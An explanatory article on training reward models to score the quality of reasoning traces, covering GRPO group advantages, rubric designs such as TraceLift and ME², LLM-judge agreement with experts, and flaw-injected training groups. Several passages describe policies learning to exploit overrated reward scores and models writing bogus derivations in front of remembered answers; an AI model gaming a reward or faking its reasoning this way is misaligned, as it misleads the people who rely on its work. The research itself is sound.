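# Training reward models to judge reasoning quality with within-group ranking and rubric scores

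## Why a correct answer is not enough to judge reasoning

A reward model reads a problem and another model's output, and scores how good the output is. Developers use these scores to choose among outputs and to train other models. In mathematics and programming, most current language models write out their working before giving the final answer or program. This working is called the reasoning trace.

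Final results are often easy to check with a verifier, an automatic check that compares an answer with the known one or runs a program against unit tests. Reasoning traces are much harder to check, and the best-known published training recipes reward only the result. A reward model for reasoning quality is meant to score the trace itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methods guide for researchers, argues for checking traces because people read them to debug a system or learn from a worked solution, and because software agents act on intermediate steps as they go, so one bad step can do damage even when the final answer is right.

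### How a reward model is built and used

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model, as Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the language model computes a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point, which it normally uses to predict the next token. To make a reward model, the developer adds a small linear layer that multiplies the list for the output's last token by learned weights and sums the result to produce a single score. Training then adjusts the weights until better outputs get higher scores. In the classic recipe, the training data are pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred, and the loss (the Bradley–Terry loss) depends only on the difference between the two scores.

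One use of the finished reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N outputs for the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, so at worst a bad score leads the user to keep a poor output from the N.

Reward models are also used in reinforcement learning. The model in training (the policy) writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats for thousands of batches. The policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs that the reward model overrates. Lambert therefore treats any learned reward as a stand-in for the real goal and warns against optimising it too hard. Where a verifier exists, developers can skip the learned model and use the verifier's 1 or 0 as the reward.

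### GRPO with four traces

Much of this training now runs on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several traces for one problem, a rollout group, and the algorithm compares each trace's reward with the others in the group. The comparison gives every trace an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the trace's reward, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

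Suppose the policy writes four traces and the verifier gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage, whatever the token contributed, so the optimiser makes all the tokens of the first and fourth traces more likely and all those of the second and third less likely.

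Now suppose all four traces reach the right answer. The mean reward is 1, so every difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, which makes every advantage 0. The policy therefore learns nothing from the group, even if one trace is a clean derivation and the other three are guesswork.

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong give no training signal, and they are common. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of size $G$ is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.9$ and $G = 8$, that is 43%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of problems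 would give no signal. About 11% would give none at any group size, because the model had solved them either every time or never. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) replaces such groups with newly sampled ones. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but it loses any difference in quality among the correct traces in the discarded groups.

Scoring the reasoning would restore a training signal. If the four correct traces receive quality scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, their advantages are roughly +1.2, −1.2, +0.7 and −0.7. But scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as in the group with two right answers and two wrong ones. If those differences of 0.01 are noise in the reward model, dividing by the standard deviation scales the noise up to a full-strength training signal.

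### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer. For example, cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of flawed solution they found behind correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards. The most common kind was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$.

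In a solution with a miracle step, the derivation wanders and breaks down, then the correct expression appears with nothing to support it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer, so they made it respond without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flawed solution. This is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

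Leading models of 2025 also used flawed reasoning to reach some of their correct answers on a set of 32 questions. The rate ranged from 4 in 29 correct answers for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the models are now old and the set contained only questions on which every correct answer from the small model had rested on bad reasoning.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Qwen3-32B, look for flaws in correct solutions from three other models, and it found them in 20–40% of cases. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on outcome rewards alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%. Penalising the flawed solutions made the model better on a competition maths test by the end of training. Its early gains were slower, apparently because shortcuts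 help a weak model before it can do the real derivation.

Ding and colleagues relied on a language model to spot the flaws, and such a model can make errors. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this problem by using synthetic word problems in which every quantity and dependency is known, so a program can check each step. They trained very small models (124 million parameters) on valid traces only. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest and least familiar problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Over half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but computed a quantity from the wrong inputs, an error that a quick reader would probably miss. The result shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning on unfamiliar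 problems, but it cannot show that outcome rewards cause the problem, because the experiment did not use reinforcement learning.

Training a model only on final answers can still produce mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited 1,768 correct solutions to logical deduction problems from a model trained this way, and 94.6% of the roughly 89,000 asserted steps followed logically. But in about one in ten solutions, the final answer did not follow from what the model had already established. How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning seems to vary a good deal with the task and with who or what does the checking.

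### Outcome, process and whole-trace rewards

The earlier 16/64 trace copies out the fraction, cancels the sixes and writes 1/4. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the trace gets full reward. The simplest outcome reward is the verifier's 1 or 0. Learned outcome reward models instead estimate, token by token, the chance that the answer will be right. As Lambert notes, their training labels come from the final answer alone, so reasoning errors don't affect the labels.

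A process reward model scores each step. Its training labels mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a good model would flag the cancellation. Ranking whole traces, though, requires combining the step scores into one number, perhaps the average or the minimum. This is awkward for long traces because reasoning models make failed attempts and then move on. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that in traces from two such models, QwQ and R1, generally more than 80% of the erroneous steps did not feed into any conclusion. Taking the minimum would give a good solution a low score because of one abandoned attempt. For the same reason, step scores on their own may be poor at picking the trace with the right answer in best-of-N selection.

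The third option is a single score for the reasoning quality of the whole trace. TraceLift, the training method that Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Correct Is Not Enough*, includes a reward model that reads the problem and the trace, without the final answer or any test results, and returns a number between 0 and 1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a related approach for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to match, and trains a verifier to grade the proof itself. In principle, a whole-trace score can penalize the cancelled sixes without penalizing the abandoned attempt. But it cannot locate the fault, and GRPO still applies the one number to every token in the trace.

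### How often the reward lands on the wrong steps

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much is lost by judging reasoning only on its final answer. They sampled 1,000 solutions to maths problems from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its long "thinking" mode off. They split each solution into steps, about five on average, and had every step judged right or wrong.

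| Final answer | Solutions | Steps | Steps the reward treats wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 | 1,928 | 350 wrong steps rewarded (18.2%) |
| Incorrect | 609 | 3,252 | 1,622 right steps penalised (49.9%) |

Exactly half of the 388 solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. In the solutions with incorrect answers, about half the steps were correct, but an outcome reward would penalize correct and incorrect steps alike.

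Both percentages depend on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade but not specially trained for it. Xie and colleagues do not name the model. It received the problem, the true answer, the earlier steps and the current step, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". It was instructed to assume that the earlier steps were correct.

Under that assumption, if step two gets a sum wrong and step three uses the bad figure without making a new error, step three counts as correct. So the 49.9% must include some steps that were locally correct but useless, and the 18.2% leaves out errors that a solution carried forward. Showing the judge the true answer could also bias it, though it is hard to say in which direction. Xie and colleagues found 89% agreement between a judge and human annotators, but that was a different judge doing a different task, matching solutions to rubric items. Eighteen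 solutions had every step marked correct and still ended in a wrong answer. Some of these may have broken off early, and others may contain errors the judge missed. The percentages are best read as rough magnitudes for one small model.

The harm from rewarding wrong steps can also be overstated. Over many rollout groups, a wrong step that makes failure more likely will appear more often in failed traces, so the penalties will outweigh the rewards. The misplaced credit slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. Averaging doesn't correct a wrong step that leaves the chance of failure unchanged, such as a bogus derivation before a remembered answer, because an outcome reward gives the policy no reason to drop it, however long training runs. The flat 30% that Ding and colleagues observed looks a lot like this.

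Xie and colleagues argue from their results that steps should be rewarded separately, and the results are evidence against any single reward for a whole trace, including a quality score. But unlike the verifier, a quality score could still rank the 194 correct solutions with no wrong steps above the 194 with at least one.

A reward model can learn to score reasoning quality from two kinds of supervision. Rubric scores rate each trace separately on named aspects of quality, while within-group rankings show only which traces for the same problem are better than others.

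## What counts as good reasoning, and how a rubric records it

Scores and rankings both depend on a definition of good reasoning, and researchers define it quite differently. Most definitions include some form of coherence, but researchers disagree about whether a good reasoning trace has to be concise, whether it has to lead to the right answer, and whether an unusual route to the answer should count against it.

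### TraceLift's rubrics

Han and colleagues wrote one rubric for programming and one for mathematics. Each rubric has five dimensions, which are named aspects of quality that an LLM judge grades separately.

| Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|
| Task understanding: does the trace grasp the task and its constraints? | Problem understanding: does it pick out the right quantities, conditions and goal? |
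| Plan quality: does the approach suit the task? | Solution strategy: does the method suit the problem, and is it efficient? |
| Step coherence: do the steps connect without contradiction? | Step coherence: do the steps connect without contradiction? |
| Action support: does the reasoning back up the final program? | Calculation correctness: are the arithmetic, algebra and unit conversions right? |
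| Non-leakage: does the trace avoid simply writing out the program? | Answer support: does the reasoning justify the answer without jumps? |

The rubric includes non-leakage because TraceLift uses one model to write the reasoning and a second, fixed model (the executor) to turn it into a program. If the trace contained the finished program, the executor would only have to copy it. A trace can therefore lose marks on non-leakage even if none of its reasoning is bad.

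The dimensions also overlap. An arithmetic slip lowers calculation correctness, and if it changes the result it lowers answer support too.

### The ME² principle

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines good reasoning for the long traces of reasoning models, which try an approach, drop it, and go back to check earlier results. It distinguishes the macro level (how the whole trace fits together) from the micro level (individual steps), and effectiveness (sound progress towards the answer) from efficiency (no wasted effort). Combining the two distinctions gives the four dimensions of the paper's ME² principle.

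| | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | The line of argument is coherent and stays on the problem | The trace opens new branches and re-checks results only when that helps |
| Micro | Each step is valid and consistent with the rest | Each step does some work, without filler or repetition |

Half of this definition concerns waste. TraceLift's rubrics mention efficiency only under solution strategy, where it refers to the mathematical method, not the length of the text. A trace that explores two dead ends, notices both, and then derives the answer soundly could lose an ME² comparison to a more direct trace, but TraceLift's mathematics rubric has no obvious place to deduct marks for the dead ends.

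Zhang and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare two traces for the same problem, and never give a trace an absolute grade. The model compares them using a directed acyclic graph of each trace, a diagram whose arrows never loop back. To build the graph, a program splits the trace into steps, and the model links each step to the earlier ones it builds on. Separate attempts within a trace appear as branches.

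For the macro dimensions, the judge reads a one-sentence summary of each part of the graph, tagged to show where branches open and merge. For the micro dimensions, it reads the full text of only the steps that lead to the final answer. A mistake in an abandoned attempt therefore can't lower the micro-effectiveness score, which avoids a problem step-by-step scoring has with long traces.

The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, picks a winner or declares a tie on each of the four dimensions, then combines these verdicts into one overall preference. Zhang and colleagues set no weights for this, so the trade-off between rigour and brevity is left to the model. For example, no written rule determines whether it should prefer a terse trace with a small gap in its reasoning or a long, careful one.

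### Certainty, errors and checkpoints

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, do without a written rubric. Their Dimension-level Reward Model computes three quantities from existing models and adds them up with fixed weights:

- Confidence is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own reasoning, plus the total log-probability of the tokens in its answer.
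- Relevance measures whether the reasoning follows from the question, draws on any documents supplied with it, and leads to the model's answer.
- Coherence is the score that an outside reward model with 70 billion parameters gives to the text.

Wang and colleagues' confidence formula measures how predictable a model's words are under the model's own probabilities, so a false statement can score high. Their introduction nonetheless describes confidence as faithfulness to the question and its context. When they sampled several traces per question and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy was slightly lower than with random choice for all three models they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 67.2% to 65.4%.

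Coherence accounted for nearly all of the improvement in that test. Used alone, it raised the same model to 78.6%, and for each of the three models the weighted mix of all three quantities scored within 0.2 percentage points of coherence alone. The test only measured finding right answers, so confidence and relevance might still track some other aspect of quality. But coherence carries 70% of the weight, so this definition of good reasoning is largely whatever the outside reward model learned to score highly.

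Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, define quality as the absence of errors. They give a language model traces with wrong answers and the correct solutions, and have it describe the errors. In their classification experiments, this produced about 250 error descriptions per subject.

To grade a new trace, the judge picks the keywords that fit it and checks only for the errors listed under those keywords. If the trace contains any of these errors, the judge marks it incorrect. The rubric includes an error only if it is very likely to make the final answer wrong, so the grade is a prediction of whether that answer is correct.

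*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for problems that include images, uses a rubric that lists steps a trace ought to contain. The method samples several traces for each problem, keeps those with the right answer, and uses a language model to extract the steps they share. These steps become checkpoints, three or four per problem on average, and a new trace's score is the fraction it reaches. The rationale is that a step found in many successful traces is probably essential. However, a valid but unusual solution may miss most of the checkpoints.

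### Three hard cases

The trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 reaches the right answer by an invalid derivation, so it should score badly on any reasonable definition of good reasoning. Han and colleagues' instructions explicitly let the judge give a low score to such a trace. Under the ME² principle, it would lose to any sound derivation on micro-effectiveness. But because it is very short, it might win both efficiency comparisons, and the outcome would then depend on how the judge weighed the criteria.

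The error rubric of Weir and colleagues handles the case awkwardly. Cancelling digits usually gives a wrong answer, so their rubric might well list it. But if the judge then flagged the 16/64 trace, their evaluation would count that as a mistake, because the answer is right. In practice, adding the rubric helped the judge catch more traces with wrong answers but also led it to wrongly flag more correct ones, partly because errors in a trace don't always change the answer. The rubric would probably never include a bogus derivation in front of a remembered answer, since it doesn't lead to failures.

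One of Jia and colleagues' own examples shows a different weakness of checkpoints. The problem asks how many rhombuses make up a telescopic door, and the answer is 20. One trace divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20, wrongly halves it to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then gives 20 as the answer anyway. A list of expected steps would presumably give credit for the division, but it has no item that deducts marks for the halving. If many successful traces shared the same invalid step, the method could even turn that step into a checkpoint.

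A plan can be mathematically correct but infeasible. Han and colleagues describe a programming task that involves computing Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The natural plan is a function that calls itself for both previous numbers, but this recomputes the same values repeatedly. The 40th number takes about 331 million calls, while a loop that keeps the last two values needs about 40 additions. The recursive program runs out of time on demanding tests.

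TraceLift's judge can catch this under task understanding, which includes constraints, or under plan quality, but only if it takes running time into account. Han and colleagues concede that a superficial judge might find the recursive plan plausible. ME² would probably miss the problem, because its efficiency dimensions concern the trace, not the program, and the recursive plan produces a short, tidy trace. (Zhang and colleagues built their data from science and mathematics problems, so they did not set out to cover this case.) An error rubric works well here, because timeouts produce failed traces from which the error can be learned.

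Whether the plan is bad depends on what the program is for. Computing the tenth Fibonacci number this way takes 177 calls, too few to make a test fail. A judge reading only the text can't always tell what the program is for, which is one reason TraceLift also measures whether a trace helps the executor.

Han and colleagues included 2,858 mathematics traces that were fluent but contained only generic filler. These traces averaged 235 words, against about 50 for the good reference traces. The judge still gave them a low average overall score of 0.29 out of 1, between traces that used the wrong operation (0.23) and traces with an arithmetic slip (0.36). The rubric gives the judge no guidance on how to score calculation correctness when a trace calculates nothing.

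Checkpoints easily catch filler, because an empty trace reaches none of them. ME² also penalises filler, under micro-efficiency. A rubric that records only errors may let it pass, since a trace that makes no claims contains no errors. Consistent with this concern, Weir and colleagues got their best training results after adding a penalty for very short traces. Confidence scores don't guard against filler either, because stock phrases are easy to predict and could raise the average log-probability.

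### Two ways of separating quality from correctness

A quality score that only repeats the verifier's result adds nothing. Han and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding the answer from their reward model, so it can't give a high score just because a result matches.

The reward model could still work out the answer for itself, since TraceLift's mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that a capable model can solve without much difficulty. Han and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the flawed mathematics traces to make each one imply a wrong answer. The mathematics data therefore contain few traces like the cancelled sixes, where bad reasoning reaches a right answer. Because sound reasoning and correct answers nearly always go together in these data, a reward model that had learned only to recognise correct answers would fit the labels well.

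Zhang and colleagues instead compare only traces that reach the correct answer, so correctness can't decide which is better. They took 64,000 problems, sampled four traces per problem from each of seven models, and kept only the traces whose answers a verifier confirmed. They adopted this filter after preliminary trials with incorrect traces, in which the judge faced choices that had no clear answer, such as whether a careful trace with one small slip and a wrong result should beat a trace that reached the right result by a spurious shortcut.

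Comparing only traces with correct answers separates reasoning quality from correctness more cleanly, and the filtered data can include correct answers reached through bad reasoning. But training then includes no failed traces, so it provides no direct evidence of how the reward model should score one. A problem also needs at least two correct traces to supply a pair, which excludes the problems the models solved least often.

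Weir and colleagues don't try to separate reasoning quality from answer correctness, because they want a substitute for the verifier in subjects where correct answers are hard to obtain. Their definition suits that purpose but would be a poor choice for ranking traces that have all reached the right answer.

### From a judge's scores to training labels

TraceLift's judge gives each of the five dimensions a pointwise label, which is an absolute score for one trace that doesn't depend on any other trace. Scores run from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place. The judge also gives an overall score on the same scale, a verdict (strong, acceptable, weak or bad) and a short explanation. It decides the overall score separately instead of summing or averaging the dimension scores, so the overall score can be inconsistent with them.

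Han and colleagues convert these numbers into two kinds of training label. Each dimension score becomes one of five classes, numbered 0 to 4. They divide the overall score by 10 and keep it as a decimal between 0 and 1.

The paper gives two rules for the classes, and they don't match. In the main text, the score is rounded to the nearest class. In the appendix, the rule is to halve the raw score and take the floor, meaning the whole number at or below the result. For a raw 7.9, half is 3.95, which rounds to class 4 but has a floor of 3. The difference is easy to see on an invented mathematics trace with the right idea and bad arithmetic:

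| Dimension | Raw score | Class by floor | Class by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 9.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Solution strategy | 7.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Step coherence | 5.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Calculation correctness | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer support | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the five labels change. With the floor, each class covers two points of the raw scale and the top class starts at 8. With rounding, the top class starts at 7 and the bottom class covers only scores below 1. The overall score is unaffected, since a 3.5 becomes 0.35 either way.

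Han and colleagues may have applied the floor when they built the dataset, since the published data format shows dimension scores as whole numbers. The later rounding would then have changed nothing. The floor seems the more likely rule, but anyone reproducing the work should check.

The mathematics labels are very uneven. Across all annotated traces, good and flawed, 38.5% are in the top class for problem understanding and only 11.5% are in the bottom two. For answer support, 83.6% are in the bottom two classes, 13.8% are in the top class, and almost none are in between. Reference traces make up 13.7% of the data, nearly the same share as that top class, so answer support looks very much like a yes-or-no label for whether the trace is the reference one, and its five classes carry little more information than two would.

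The judge may not have graded every reference trace. The data format allows these traces a verdict of "positive", which is not one of the four verdicts the judge can return, so some of them may have received top marks by rule.

### What the judge sees and the reward model doesn't

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge has to verify many intermediate steps. TraceLift makes this easier by giving its judge the final answer or program along with the problem and the trace, so the judge can at least see whether the trace is heading toward the right answer.

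The reward model then has to reproduce the judge's labels without that information. In programming, its input may lack some of what determines the label. Suppose a task has two good solutions, one that sorts a list and one that uses a lookup table, and a trace plans the sort. If the reference program also sorts, the judge will give action support a high score. If the reference program uses the table, the judge may give the same trace a low score. The reward model receives the same problem and trace in both cases. If the two cases were equally common, it could do no better than assign each label a probability of one half, however much training data it had.

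A math problem normally determines its answer, so the reward model can in principle recover the missing information. But it has to solve the problem to do so, which means that judging answer support also involves judging correctness.

The visible answer can also bias the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of LLM judges, in which the judge ignores broken steps and looks only at whether the final result is correct. TraceLift's instructions warn against this, but its mathematics data rarely test whether the judge follows them, because the flawed traces are meant to end in wrong answers.

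### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Han and colleagues check their reward model against the judge's labels rather than human grades, so support for the labels must come from studies of other judges. Those studies' results vary widely, even in direction.

The largest of these studies, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), found that four of seven LLM judges graded university-level proofs too generously. The judges and 48 experts graded the same solutions, which five models had written for 272 problems. Among these four judges, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

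In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the LLM graded too harshly. On two categories of rubric item, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same grade 87% and 95% of the time, while the LLM matched the graduates 67% and 82% of the time. It often found real mistakes but treated minor ones as major. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to omit, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution. This last error is a concern for TraceLift, because its judge sees a reference program or answer.

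The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in many ways, including who wrote the proofs. The generous judges read proofs by language models and the harsh one read proofs by students. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also suggests that authorship matters. Its main judge, measured against one expert's grades, passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people, scoring 0.60 when the passing score was 0.5. It scored 0 on solutions written by language models, which also write reasoning traces.

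Experts don't agree perfectly with one another, which limits what a judge's agreement with an expert can show. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders marked 65 answers independently, and their grades correlated at only 0.49 before they discussed their differences. Agreement among LLM judges can also make them look more reliable than they are. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three LLM judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). Averaging several judges' scores would not fix an error they share.

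Judges do better on narrow yes-or-no questions. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts wrote specific criteria, and judges and experts marked whether each response met them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59. Xie and colleagues got a kappa of 0.76 on 664 rubric items, though two of them were the human annotators. By contrast, in *RefGrader* (2025), LLMs graded competition proofs from 0 to 7. Their grades correlated with the human grades but were often off, usually by one grade. In TraceLift, an error of that size could easily move a label into the next class.

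Averages can hide a grader's errors on individual proofs, because the errors partly cancel. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' averages on basic and advanced proof problems. Those correlations are excellent for ranking models, but they don't show whether the individual marks are accurate enough to train a reward model, which learns from individual labels.

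Good agreement on one rubric dimension does not guarantee good agreement on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how models plan experiments, checked judges' scores for individual traces against experts' scores. For predictive reasoning, two experts' scores averaged 1.82 and 1.94 out of 2 on the 17 traces that both judges had scored 2, and 0.33 and 0 on the three that both had scored 0. For the design of experiments that distinguish between hypotheses, agreement was positive but too inconsistent for the paper to treat the scores as validated.

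TraceLift's labels are absolute grades for individual model-written traces, the kind of grading judges do worst. But its mathematics problems are easy, the judge has the answer, and most of the flaws are serious enough to change the result, so the judge can probably tell a good mathematics trace from a flawed one. The difference between a class 2 and a class 3 is much less reliable. The programming labels are also less reliable than the mathematics ones, because a programming problem may have several good plans.

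Zhang and colleagues checked their labels against the preferences of three human experts, who compared 400 pairs of traces. The experts agreed with the labels on 90.0% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, which is good agreement for a judgement as loose as overall reasoning quality. However, the pairs were a favourable selection, because Zhang and colleagues had run each comparison several times in both presentation orders and discarded every pair on which the judge was inconsistent or undecided.

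## Building groups of good and flawed traces

When all the traces in a group answer the same problem, the reward model can't use topic or difficulty to pick the better one. If a training pair instead contained a clean solution to an apple-counting problem and a confused attempt at an olympiad inequality, the model could pick the better trace by noticing which problem is easier, without using the reasoning. Comparing within one problem also matches how developers use the scores, since best-of-N selection and GRPO both compare traces for a single problem.

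But using the same problem for every trace in a group only removes the differences that the problem causes. The traces can still differ in length, wording and author, and a reward model can learn to rely on any of these that correlates with the labels. Which of them correlate depends on where the flawed traces come from. Han and colleagues make flawed traces by deliberately damaging good ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare traces that models wrote while trying to solve the problem.

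### Injecting flaws into a good trace

TraceLift trains its reward model on TraceLift-Groups, a dataset that starts from 3,000 GSM8K problems and 3,000 from OpenCodeReasoning, a collection of programming problems with worked reasoning. A script cleans each problem's worked solution, which becomes the good trace, or reference, in that problem's group.

The script follows fixed rules. In programming, it cuts off the text where the model's thinking ends, or earlier if a block of code or the reference program appears first. In mathematics, it deletes the marker that introduces the final answer, along with some calculator annotations. The answer usually remains in the text, because it is calculated in the last step of a GSM8K solution.

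A language model then receives the cleaned reference and the name and definition of one type of flaw, and rewrites the trace to include that flaw. Its instructions are to make small local changes, keep the original wording, order and style, and give no hint that anything is wrong. For mathematics, the model may insert the error in up to four places and must then redo the later calculations so that the trace stays consistent and reaches a wrong answer. The programming instructions don't include this requirement, so a flawed plan could still lead to a working program.

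Each subject has seven types of flaw. In programming, they are a wrong algorithm, a missing edge case, an off-by-one error, a false invariant (a mistaken claim about what stays true while a loop runs), a plan too slow for the input size, a vague pseudo-solution, and a long irrelevant explanation.

An invented problem shows how the mathematics version works. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill?

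| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | The baker makes 6 × 8 = 48 rolls. After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18 are left. They fill 18 ÷ 3 = 6 bags. |
| Arithmetic slip | The baker makes 6 × 8 = 54 rolls. After the sale, 54 − 30 = 24 are left. They fill 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. |
| Wrong operation | The baker makes 6 × 8 = 48 rolls. After the sale, there are 48 + 30 = 78. They fill 78 ÷ 3 = 26 bags. |
| Premature answer | The baker makes 6 × 8 = 48 rolls. After the sale, 48 − 30 = 18 are left, so the baker fills 18 bags. |

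Only the arithmetic slip contains a false calculation. The other two flawed traces calculate correctly but calculate the wrong thing, or stop too soon.

Han and colleagues then filter the traces. For programming, they discard empty rewrites and any that contain code, then near-duplicates, very short traces and traces without a recognised flaw type. For mathematics, they remove duplicates and keep a group only if it has at least four flawed traces, the number that each training step uses. This leaves 2,989 of the 3,000 mathematics problems.

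Han and colleagues take this high survival rate as a sign that the process rarely fails to produce enough valid flawed traces. But none of the filters checks that a trace actually contains the flaw. A rewrite that left the reasoning sound would pass, and only the LLM judge's score might reveal the problem. For mathematics, a script could have caught many such cases by comparing the last number in the trace with the known answer.

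### What the mathematics groups contain

Han and colleagues give a detailed breakdown only for the mathematics half. The 2,989 groups in that half contain 18,764 flawed traces, or about six per reference.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Share of flawed traces | Mean judge score (0–1) | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | A calculation gives the wrong number | 14.0% | 0.36 | 49.9 |
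| Dropped case | A condition, item or last step is missing | 10.9% | 0.32 | 55.6 |
| Premature answer | An intermediate value becomes the answer | 14.8% | 0.37 | 44.2 |
| Unit mismatch | The trace confuses units, rates or quantities | 13.9% | 0.25 | 56.9 |
| Unsupported jump | A conclusion has no steps behind it | 15.2% | 0.32 | 49.2 |
| Verbose filler | Generic text replaces useful mathematics | 15.2% | 0.29 | 235.4 |
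| Wrong operation | The trace uses the wrong operation or formula | 15.9% | 0.23 | 50.2 |

No single type of flaw dominates, so a reward model can't do well by learning to spot only one. But the mean scores all fall between 0.23 and 0.37, so a typical group has one good trace and about six bad ones, with little in between. Such groups provide plenty of evidence for telling good traces from bad ones, but almost none for telling good traces from slightly better ones, which a reward model often has to do once a policy has become competent.

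The judge's dimension scores suggest what the flaws damaged. Few traces score low on problem understanding, and most score low on answer support. The other three dimensions fall in between, with 20.8% of traces in the two lowest classes for solution strategy, 52.5% for step coherence and 72.1% for calculation correctness. Han and colleagues see this as a strength of the design because most flawed traces still discuss the right problem, so the reward model can't reject them just for being off topic.

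The 72.1% for calculation correctness is harder to explain. If the references all get top marks, only about 6% of the flawed traces reach either of the top two classes on this dimension. Yet premature answers and wrong operations account for 31% of the flawed traces, and their arithmetic can be correct, as in the baker example. The rewriting model was also told to avoid false sums except in arithmetic slips. It may have added them anyway, but it seems more likely that the judge, which could see the right answer, lowered the calculation score because the result was wrong. If so, calculation correctness partly repeats answer support, and the reward model gets less separate information from its five dimensions than one would expect from their names.

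### Groups of naturally written traces

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, TRM-Preference, only from traces with correct answers, written by seven models of 1.7 billion to 120 billion parameters, without injecting flaws. A problem could have up to 28 such traces, but the dataset includes at most four pairs per problem so that problems with many correct traces don't dominate the data.

The judge compares the traces using graphs of their steps. A script finds the steps by first splitting each trace at blank lines. This produces too many fragments, because models also use blank lines to lay out formulas. The script therefore joins each fragment to the one before it unless it opens with a word that usually starts a new step, such as "so" or "but".

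A language model then goes through the steps in order and chooses the earlier step or steps that each one continues. It chooses only from the steps on the current branch and the last step of each other branch, because using the whole history would be slow and might cause errors. If a trace contains the setup of an equation, an abandoned attempt to factor it, and a solution using the quadratic formula, the factoring and the formula should both attach to the setup. The graph then forks at the setup, and the factoring is a dead end. Finally, the script merges each unbranched run of steps into a single node.

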